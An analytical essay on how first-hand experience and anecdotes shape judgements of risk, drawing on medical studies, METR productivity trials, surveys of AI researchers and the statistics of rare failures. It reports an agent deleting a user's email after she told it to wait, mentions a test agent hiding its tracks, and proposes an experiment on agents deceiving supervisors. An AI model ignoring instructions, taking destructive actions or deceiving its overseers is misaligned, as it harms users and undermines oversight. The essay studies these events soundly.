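Research on *decisions from experience* suggests the opposite. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to choose between two gambles. Some read the exact odds first, while others learned about the gambles by drawing from them as often as they liked. Those who drew tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, and those who read the odds tended to err in the other direction. Most people who drew stopped after a few draws, and a small sample usually contains too few rare outcomes or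 none. They also gave more weight to their latest draws, so a rare outcome seen early counted for less.

Whether people give a risk too little or too much weight depends largely on whether the event has happened to them, and how recently. An engineer whose coding agent has never deleted a file has no example to recall and may give the risk too little weight, while one who lost a day's work to an agent last week has a vivid example and may give it too much. After a year without trouble, the second engineer may well drift back towards the first one's view. Reading about other people's incidents can also supply a vivid example.

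Both effects may be at work in Ly's study. Physicians saw an average of 56.5 patients with shortness of breath, and 1.2% of such visits ended in a diagnosis of embolism, or fewer than one diagnosis per physician. Many physicians would have gone years without one and may have grown too relaxed because they had seen so few cases. A strong reaction to a diagnosis could have offset that error. The Ontario physicians had less need of such a reaction, because most of them already had guidelines favouring the drug and were, if anything, too cautious with it.

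### Developers who felt faster

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience that contains no incident at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared how fast AI made programmers feel with how fast it made them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects that they knew well. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The trial measured:

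change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine learning experts whom METR asked for predictions were further off, expecting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

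The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way, and more hours of use would not have shown them. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which a person could easily mistake for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this caused the slowdown.

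After learning the result, one participant accepted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that AI might have caused a slowdown a few months earlier, but found a slowdown "much much harder to believe now" because models had improved. The developer also admitted to keeping some tasks out of the study, including ones too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

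That problem grew in METR's next trial, which started in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both intervals ranged from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

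Later evidence leaves little doubt that the slowdown was specific to the tools of early 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week review in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

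Developers who say that AI speeds them up are probably right by now, but the 2025 trial shows that they would have said so even if it hadn't, so their impression is poor evidence of how much they gain. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times higher, depending on how the question was worded.

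METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in that survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they learned from the trial to distrust the feeling of working faster. It also considers it possible that they gave the trial too much weight, or that their work differs from other people's. If they did give it too much weight, then like the physicians in Ontario, they let a striking result of their own outweigh the rest of the evidence.

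### Doctors, bankers and AI researchers

The evidence from central bankers is the best reason to expect similar effects among AI researchers. Central bankers are also specialists who argue over shared data about an uncertain future, and their own experiences still influenced them despite their expertise and good staff forecasts. The METR trial showed that professional software developers can misjudge AI tools even after many hours of using them.

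The comparison is limited because the studies of doctors measured decisions about the next patient, whereas an AI researcher who ranks risks is stating an opinion about the world, often in public and over years. That opinion may be steadier than a prescription, because colleagues can challenge it and the researcher has a reputation for consistency to protect. It may also be harder to correct, because the researcher has no next patient whose outcome could show that it was wrong.

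Many AI failures are found by people looking for them. A tester who builds a trap for a model and expects it to lie in one session in 30 should not become much more worried when it lies. The same lie could change the mind of a product engineer who had thought such lies impossible.

Self-blame may affect experts' judgement as much as the memory of an incident does. If regret over one's own actions explains the warfarin result, engineers who release an agent that damages a customer's files should become more cautious. Engineers who hold back a useful medical tool will seldom hear from the patients it could have helped. The two errors would then affect engineers' judgement differently, even if they did equal harm.

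A laboratory could test this with a design like the one in Ontario. It would ask its staff every few months how likely they thought various AI failures were, both before and after an agent caused an incident during someone's shift. Exposure to the incident would depend on the rota, not on anyone's prior worries. Researchers could compare the exposed person's answers before and after the incident with those of colleagues who had been off duty. They could also ask about an unrelated worry, such as copyright disputes, as a control equivalent to the control drug in Ontario.

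### When an incident should change a mind

Reacting to an incident is not in itself a bias, and ignoring one would be a mistake too. How far an estimate should move depends on how much the person knew before. Suppose that someone's knowledge is worth *n* past uses of a system, of which a share *p* failed. If the next use fails as well, the estimate should become:

new estimate = (n × p + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

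How much one incident should change an expert's estimate depends on how much evidence the estimate already rests on. A physician who believes, based on 10,000 cases in clinical trials, that 3% of patients bleed on a drug should raise that estimate only to 3.01% after seeing one more bleed. An engineer who guesses that a new agent fails in 3% of tasks, and whose guess deserves only as much weight as 20 observed tasks, should raise it to 7.6% after seeing one failure.

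AI researchers are more often in the engineer's position than the physician's, because each new model makes experience with the last one less relevant. They rarely accumulate as many relevant cases as doctors do with a drug prescribed for decades, so some reactions to an incident that would be excessive in a doctor are reasonable in someone who works with a system released last month.

The formula also applies after successes. If the engineer's next 20 tasks all succeed, the estimate should fall from 7.6% to 3.9%. Someone who revises after every failure but never after a success will become steadily more alarmed even if the system's failure rate stays the same. Worry can also fade faster than the evidence justifies. The physicians in Ly's study saw, on average, fewer than one patient with shortness of breath every ten days, so if their extra caution did vanish that quickly, new evidence can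 hardly have been the reason.

An incident should also change only the beliefs it bears on. A patient's bleed on warfarin is evidence about the drug's bleeding risk, but not about how well it prevents strokes. Anyone who doubted that an AI agent could hide its tracks should change their mind when one does so in a test, as in the case Christiano described in Toronto. That incident is much weaker evidence about how soon companies will let such agents run a power grid, and a researcher who becomes surer about that as well is reading too much into one vivid case.

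## What surveys show about researchers' work and their priorities

If incidents sway AI researchers as they sway doctors and central bankers, researchers who do different work should have different worries. Surveys find such differences, but most are small, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether researchers' work caused their worries.

### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys. They found 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Its 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started it. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and 3,718 people named the one thing that worried them most about AI.

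The most common worry was malicious use, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

That last figure depends on how the team sorted the answers, giving each one up to three of 51 categories. Worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified dangers (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) had separate categories. Together with existential risk, these would make up 12.0%, more than malicious use, if no answer fell into more than one of the five. Karanam, who did most of the coding, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about control or alignment than about extinction.

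Grouping the answers also raises the total for concerns about how people use AI, with nearly a quarter mentioning malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. More of these researchers worried about what people do with AI than about what AI might do by itself, but the ratio is closer to two to one than readers would expect from the 3% headline figure.

The team then compared groups of researchers.

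| Main worry | Share in one group | Share in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women: 8% | Men: 4% |
| Hype | Staff of firms: 7% | Researchers elsewhere: 4% |
| Jobs | Staff of firms: 9% | Researchers elsewhere: 7% |
| Environment | Staff of firms: 0% | Universities and research organisations: 2% |
| Existential risk or alignment | Think AGI is inevitable: 5% | Think it is not: 1% |
| Hype | Think AGI is inevitable: 2% | Think it is not: 10% |

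(AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but O'Donovan and colleagues left respondents to define it for themselves.)

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry, but 92% of women named something else. Because 81% of respondents were men, the men who named bias outnumbered the women who did by more than two to one. Guesses about a researcher's main worry based on gender or employer would usually be wrong.

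Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Testing all 51 categories on the five characteristics of interest would take 255 comparisons, about 13 of which would look significant by chance. The team ran only some of these comparisons and does not say how many. It also reports the same p-value, 0.00002, for three different comparisons, so at least one is probably an error. Still, the gaps over hype are so wide that chance is unlikely to explain them in a sample this large.

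Researchers' concerns varied more with their expectations about AI than with their type of employer. Those who thought AGI inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment, whereas Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was much the same in academia and industry. This counts somewhat against the idea that working close to commercial AI makes people more afraid of it, or less. But a "firm" in this survey could be a bank, a hospital supplier or a laboratory building the most capable models, so the comparison could have missed a difference confined to a few laboratories.

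The researchers' answers also date from the summer of 2024, long before anyone could have heard of the sock-puppet agent that Christiano described in Toronto.

### Familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked at what researchers had read. (*P(doom)* is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

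Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the safety term *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. It means the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements. Field found that those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that users could always turn it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who believed advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

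Field describes these clusters as two worldviews. The correlations show that researchers who hold one opinion in a cluster tend to hold the others, but the correlations would look much the same if researchers were spread evenly between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle.

The least concerned participants knew the fewest safety concepts. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The relationship looks stronger in another comparison, where 15% of those who knew the term *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

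That 15% is only about four people, because about 23% of participants, or some 25 people, knew the term. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. Their average on the off-switch was 1.29 out of 5, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, then four of the other 18 who knew it agreed, or 22%. The gap between 22% and 41% could easily be chance.

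Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. Neither inference is reliable, because people read about what already interests them.

Field ran one experiment that avoids this problem. Software assigned each participant at random to read one of four passages: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about technology in general, a vivid near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. When participants rated the statements again afterwards, their opinions had barely changed. Only 87 people completed this second rating, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected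 only a large effect. A few minutes' reading was also unlikely to overturn a professional's opinion.

Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This can be consistent with the 3.4% in O'Donovan's survey, because a researcher who sees a one in 20 chance of catastrophe may think it deserves attention and still name the misinformation spreading today when allowed only one worry.

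### Experts on their own ground

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to connecting people's work with their judgements. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

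These specialists in AI risk needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on the subject to qualify. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

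Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or skill at hacking), competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that there is little reason to rank the five.

Saeri and colleagues also showed all 272 experts the full list of 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led again, chosen by 26.8%, ahead of concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance, where people trust or depend on AI too much, ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th for severity.

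Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or experts may care about something that the severity scale left out. The second seems more likely for overreliance. The study's definition includes emotional dependence and weakened social ties, while the scale measures harms such as deaths, financial losses, environmental damage and civil rights violations. It would have been hard to use that scale to rate the harm to a million people who each lose a little skill or see less of their friends.

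A third possibility is that almost every expert has seen overreliance first-hand, in students, colleagues or themselves, whereas few have encountered an AI-designed weapon. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare the 111 panellists who claimed expertise in overreliance with the other 161. If the 111 chose it as a top concern no more often than the rest, its high ranking can't come from specialists promoting their own subject. If they chose it often but rated its severity low, the scale would be the likelier explanation. Neither result would show which panellists had experienced the problem themselves.

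The study is poorly suited to detecting the effect of experience, for two reasons. Panellists read each other's reasoning, which is the purpose of a Delphi study but tends to weaken the influence of each person's own work experience. Of the 227 or so who named their type of employer, only 9 worked for a frontier AI company, so few panellists had access to unreleased models. The panellists disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks without past cases to count.

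### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude from their survey that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology." They take the idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that confidence in a technology does not simply rise as people get closer to it.

*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post, describes one of MacKenzie's cases, the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how they had arrived at them and had doubts. People who used the figures without producing them were more confident. The greatest doubt came from people alienated from the missile programme, such as the politician Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident users form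 a dip in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

The blog post objects that the horizontal axis mixes closeness with politics, since a supporter of bombers might have known the test data as well as any supporter of missiles. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, points out that many climate scientists both build and use models, so it is hard to say who is a producer. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing their models' flaws. If that holds for AI, builders' doubts about a system would be a poor guide to how many faults it has.

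To find a certainty trough in AI, a survey would have to measure how close respondents are to building AI and how certain they are. It would also have to include the investors, executives and officials in the middle, who rely on AI without building it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much each respondent's job involved AI (75% answered "mostly"), but they report no question about certainty, and they surveyed nobody in the middle group.

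Their evidence is the variety of the answers, which doesn't show that any individual researcher is in doubt. If 100 researchers were each certain of a different worry, their answers would still vary widely. The paper's closest measure of certainty is a question about whether AI companies may train on public text and images, to which 5% of researchers and 25% of the British public answered "don't know". This seems to suggest that people closer to AI are more certain, but the trough also predicts doubt among people far from it, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the claim.

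In Field's survey, the safety researchers gave some of the most extreme answers, while academics averaged close to the midpoint on most statements. This may contradict the trough, depending on whether people who test AI for dangerous behaviour are closer to the technology than people who train it. The survey included only seven safety researchers, so it is weak evidence either way.

The trough may describe an earlier dispute better. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, found that the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 that AI threatened humanity's existence came from prominent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable. By 2026 those giving such warnings included Hinton, Bengio and Christiano, who had helped build the technology. Such people may be a minority among researchers, as O'Donovan's survey suggests, but distance from the work can't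 explain their alarm.

### Which came first, the work or the worry

None of these studies measured personal exposure. Employer, gender and familiarity with safety terms are stand-ins for it. Two people at the same firm may have quite different encounters with AI if one tests agents all day and the other tunes a search engine.

The links with employer and familiarity may also reflect reverse causation, in which the worry leads to the work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young researchers already fear losing control of AI. Half of those 100 go into AI safety, as do 2% of the other 900.

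| | Enter AI safety | Do other work |
|---|---|---|
| Already fear loss of control | 50 | 50 |
| Do not | 18 | 882 |
| Share who fear it | 74% | 5% |

A survey taken afterwards would find that safety researchers were about 14 times as likely as others to fear loss of control, even though nobody in the example had changed their mind. The percentages would be the same if all 1,000 had started with the same opinion and doing safety work had made people fear loss of control.

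Departures can hide a real effect in the same way. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. If others who become alarmed by their work also leave, a survey of company staff will mostly cover people whom the work did not alarm, and will underestimate its effect.

Gender is an imperfect stand-in for personal exposure, though it avoids the problem of reverse causation because worrying about bias doesn't change a researcher's gender. Women may name bias more often because biased systems have treated them badly, because social position shapes what people notice (the claim of standpoint theory), or because more of them work in fields that study bias. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

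The differences by employer are just as open to interpretation. Researchers in companies may complain about hype after years of impossible requests from customers. The 2% shortfall in company researchers who worry about the environment might reflect better knowledge of the systems' energy use, reluctance to criticise their employer, or environmentally minded researchers choosing to work elsewhere.

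### Hinton and Patel change their minds

People who publicly explain why they changed their views describe the order of events, which the surveys don't record. In two well-known cases, first-hand use played different roles in the change.

In a May 2023 interview with Wired, Hinton said that part of his alarm came from Google's language model PaLM explaining why a joke was funny, something he had told people for years that AI wouldn't be able to do for a long time. This was personal exposure, and a single success was enough to refute his prediction. He also argued that PaLM was far simpler than a brain yet could reason in ways he had thought would need something much closer to one. In other interviews that month, he added that identical copies of a digital model can share whatever each of them learns, which brains can't do. He had once expected machines to surpass people in 30 to 50 years,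 but now thought 5 to 20 was more likely.

The joke could show only that PaLM had an ability Hinton had thought was far off. His shorter forecast depends more on the arguments about brains and copies, which anyone could assess without using a model.

First-hand use of language models made the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect AGI later, but public results later helped change that forecast. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel described spending more than 100 hours trying to build tools from the models to help produce the podcast. The models did respectable work but did not improve with practice and feedback as a human assistant would. Patel gave a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts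 in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

That progress consists of public results. A proof can persuade someone who has never used the model that wrote it, so Patel's second change of mind did not require personal exposure. The results also do not show that the first-hand evidence was wrong, because a model can prove theorems and still be a poor assistant. Patel had to decide whether the public results or the first-hand evidence was the better guide to AI research.

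People do not always know what changed their minds, which weakens both accounts. Hinton may remember the joke because it makes a good story, when it was mostly months of reading about larger models that changed his mind. The cases are also a selected sample, since researchers who try a new model and keep their old opinions seldom give interviews about it. Both men mainly revised how soon they expected AI to reach some level of ability, and expecting that level ten years sooner could make a person worry more about any of several risks, such as takeover, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

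### A study that could isolate the effect

A randomised experiment could separate what people learn first-hand from what they could learn by reading. It would begin by asking several hundred researchers to divide 100 points among a list of risks, according to how much attention each deserves, and to record the systems and failures they have already met. The organisers would then draw lots to put each researcher into one of four groups:

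- **Testers** spend a week trying to make an AI agent deceive its supervisor.
- **Readers** each study the full log of one tester's week, including every session in which the agent behaved well.
- **Reviewers** spend the week looking for wrong answers in ordinary customer conversations.
- **Controls** carry on with their usual work.

Everyone would divide the 100 points again after a week and after six months. Because testers and readers have the same record of failures and successes, a difference between them would come from the testers' firsthand experience. A difference between readers and controls would show the effect of the information. If testers gave more points to deception and reviewers gave more to reliability, the experiment would have reproduced the disagreement between the hypothetical tester and builder in people who did not choose their jobs.

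It would need far more participants than Field had. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

people per group = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 20 points and d is 5, each group needs 16 × 4² = 256 people. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's first answer reduces that to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original number, or 131 people per group and 524 in all. Under the same assumptions, groups of 22, like those in Field's reading experiment, could reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more.

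If the testers' views did shift more than the readers', the testers might be overreacting to a vivid week, like the doctors in Ontario, or they might have noticed something missing from the logs. The organisers could find out by asking both groups to predict how often the agent would deceive its supervisor in new sessions, and then running those sessions. If the testers' predictions were no more accurate than the readers', it would be hard to argue that their extra worry came from knowing the agent better.

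A week is a small part of a career, and the researchers who volunteered might be unusually willing to change their minds. A large laboratory could run a longer study with its new staff. Many of them could start equally well on a safety team or a product team, so the laboratory could assign their first post at random, ask about their priorities before they start, and keep asking for several years, including after they leave.

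## What an anecdote can establish about how often a system fails

Most people who hear about an AI failure learn only about the session that went wrong, while someone who reads a tester's full log also sees the sessions in which the AI agent behaved well.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, had deleted her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had tried it for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, where it performed well. She then connected it to her larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie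 mistake".

### What one report can prove

If Yue's account is accurate, an agent can delete email after its user has told it to wait. Published accounts differ on how much was deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, and Goldman reports the entire inbox. The difference affects how severe the failure was, but any of the three accounts, if true, would prove that such a failure is possible.

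One failure also sets a lower bound on how often the system has failed. If people had sent such agents 10 million requests by that day, at least one request in 10 million had gone wrong. The bound is certain but usually far too low to be very useful.

A report can also reveal a mechanism. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software condenses older text to make room, which is called compaction. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletions to a compaction that dropped Yue's instruction while the agent was processing a large amount of email. That would explain why weeks of trials on a test inbox had gone well, and it gives other people a specific cause to check.

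Doctors have long argued about how much a single case can prove, because many side effects of drugs first come to light in a report on one or two patients. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case that can establish a drug's role without further study:

- The damaged tissue contains the drug itself, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of the drug triamterene.
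- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers where someone has applied aspirin.
- A physical or chemical test confirms that the drug caused the damage.
- The patient has an infection from the same organism that was in the product.

A kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene doesn't prove that the drug caused it, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Aronson and Hauben add that even in the clearest cases, measuring the size of the risk requires separate data.

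An agent's log can meet a similar standard if it records each delete command and the text in the model's context at the time. The news coverage alone is good evidence that the agent deleted Yue's email but weaker evidence that compaction was the reason.

Some effects are so large that one case is persuasive even without a physical trace. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. Suppose it had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, and came loose within ten seconds of the treatment. Glasziou and colleagues compare the two rates:

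rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

The bead never came out by itself, so the calculation uses 0.5 instead of zero to avoid dividing by zero. They suggest that a ratio above 10 very likely reflects a real effect if chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time. By that standard, nobody needs a control group to conclude that the agent emptied Yue's inbox, because hundreds of emails don't normally disappear while their owner is watching.

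Glasziou and colleagues still wanted to know how often the treatment worked, and warned that people tend to report successes more than failures. In the one case series they found, it had worked for 15 of 19 children. They also pointed out that doctors have been badly misled about treatments such as hormone replacement therapy, where the ratio was only about 2. Many disputes about AI concern differences of that size, such as whether a new model makes up facts twice as often as the last one, and a striking case can't settle them.

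### One story, two likelihood ratios

How much a report should change an estimate of how often a system fails depends on how the report reached its audience. The likelihood ratio measures this effect by dividing the probability of the report if one hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose two camps disagree about how often an agent destroys a user's files. One thinks it happens once in 10,000 uses, and the other thinks once in 1,000,000. In advance, they choose a researcher who will use the agent 200 times and report the result whatever happens. If the failure rate is *p* and uses are independent, the chance that the researcher sees at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

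| Evidence | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 | If the rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen researcher sees a failure | 1.98% | 0.02% | about 99 |
| At least one of 50,000 researchers sees a failure | almost 100% | 99.995% | about 1 |

A failure seen by the chosen researcher is strong evidence for the higher rate. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

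Someone who had given the higher rate a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should now put the odds at 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, which is a chance of about 92%.

Now suppose that 50,000 researchers each use the agent 200 times, and a journalist looks for one who has lost files. About 990 of them will have seen a failure if the higher rate is true, and about 10 if the lower rate is true. Either way, the journalist will almost certainly find someone to interview. The researcher in the article may tell exactly the same story as the one chosen in advance, but a reader who started at 10% should stay there.

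The ratio also depends on how many of the people who see a failure choose to post about it. If one in ten does, the higher rate would produce about 99 posts and the lower rate about one, so finding only one post would practically rule out the higher rate. If one in 1,000 does, the expected numbers are about 1 and 0.01, and finding only one post favours the higher rate by about 37 to 1. Someone who hears one story without knowing how readily people post such things can't tell which calculation applies.

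The person who saw the failure has better evidence than readers of the article. That person would have noticed 200 clean uses just as surely as a failure, so until they hear from anyone else, their ratio is still about 99. They may reasonably be alarmed by an event that should leave readers unmoved. The gap should close once both sides know how the other 49,999 researchers fared.

### What a claim about frequency needs

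An anecdote can support a claim about how often a system fails only if the person would have reported the result whether or not the system failed. The claim also needs a known number of uses and a rule, set beforehand, for what counts as a use and what counts as a failure.

A system's failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per step or per task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, said that a system that is 95% accurate on individual steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 steps correctly 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. A defender could then accurately cite a failure rate of 5% per step, and a critic could accurately cite one of about 64% per task.

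False alarms matter most when the failure is rare. Suppose that one researcher in 1,000 would mistake something harmless, such as a file they had moved and forgotten, for damage by the agent. The chance that the chosen researcher reports damage then rises from 1.98% to 2.08% under the higher failure rate, and from 0.02% to 0.12% under the lower one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 17. Checking the log before counting the event would bring the ratio most of the way back to 99.

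A researcher who decides what counts as a failure only after seeing it can also overestimate how often it happens. If an agent can misbehave in 100 alarming ways, each occurring once in 10,000 uses on average, a person who uses it 200 times has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. Dividing one such failure by the 200 uses would give a rate for that kind of misbehaviour 50 times too high.

### No failures in 500 uses, or one in 200

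People also draw conclusions from experience without failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. They recommended a formula that the statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand had popularised in 1983, now called the *rule of three*:

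95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which *n* uses without a failure would be only 5% likely, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule when there are more than 30 cases.

An engineer with 500 clean uses can say only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, or one in 167. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean uses, and ruling out 1 in 1,000,000 would take 3 million. Few people will use one version of a model that often, so personal experience can't distinguish a rare failure from a very rare one. The limit also applies only to uses like those in the sample. If Yue's agent had handled 500 requests in the test inbox without failing,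 she could have put a limit on its failure rate in small inboxes, but not in one large enough to trigger a compaction.

The upper limit is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use it to be cautious may get worse results when they feed it into later calculations, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. Suppose the engineer knows of one failure in 10,000 uses of a very similar agent. Adding the 500 clean uses gives one in 10,500, or about 95 failures in the next million uses. A company that planned for the upper limit would prepare for 6,000 failures, and might spend money on them that it needed for another problem. It can be hard to decide whether the other agent is similar enough for its record to count.

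If a system fails once in *n* uses, a standard 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.025 ÷ n to 5.6 ÷ n. For one failure in 200 uses, that is 0.013% to 2.8%, or about one in 7,900 to one in 36. The top of the range is more than 200 times the bottom, so someone who reports one failure in 200 tries may have met a problem that most regular users will encounter or one that most never will.

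Both rates in the dispute over the file-destroying agent lie below that interval. Even at the higher rate, 1 in 10,000, the researcher had only a 2% chance of seeing a failure. A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses included in it. The ratio of 99 means that the higher rate explains the result much better than the lower one, but a rate of 1 in 100 would explain it 44 times better than the higher rate does.

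Textbook formulas for confidence intervals can also be unreliable with so few failures. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, compare four common ones and argue for judging the margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of one percentage point is imprecise for a rate of 0.5%, because it is twice as large as the rate itself. For one failure in 200 uses, the Wald interval, the simplest of the four, runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

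### How medical anecdotes have turned out

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) checked how often medical anecdotes were right by following up 47 reports of new side effects that four leading journals had published in 1963. Of these, 28 had been convincing from the start, for example because the reaction followed immediately or came back when the patient took the drug again. After 18 years, further evidence had confirmed only seven of the other 19.

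Readers have drawn opposite lessons from these figures. Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, notes that 35 of the 47 reports were correct and calls that record "amazingly good" for unstructured observations. Venning worried more about the 12 unconfirmed reports, because a regulator that acted on every unconvincing anecdote might be wrong nearly two times in three. Some of the 12 may have been true but too rare for anyone to report again. Both readings are reasonable. For someone with a new anecdote, the useful lesson is that the evidence within a report greatly affected how likely it was to be confirmed.

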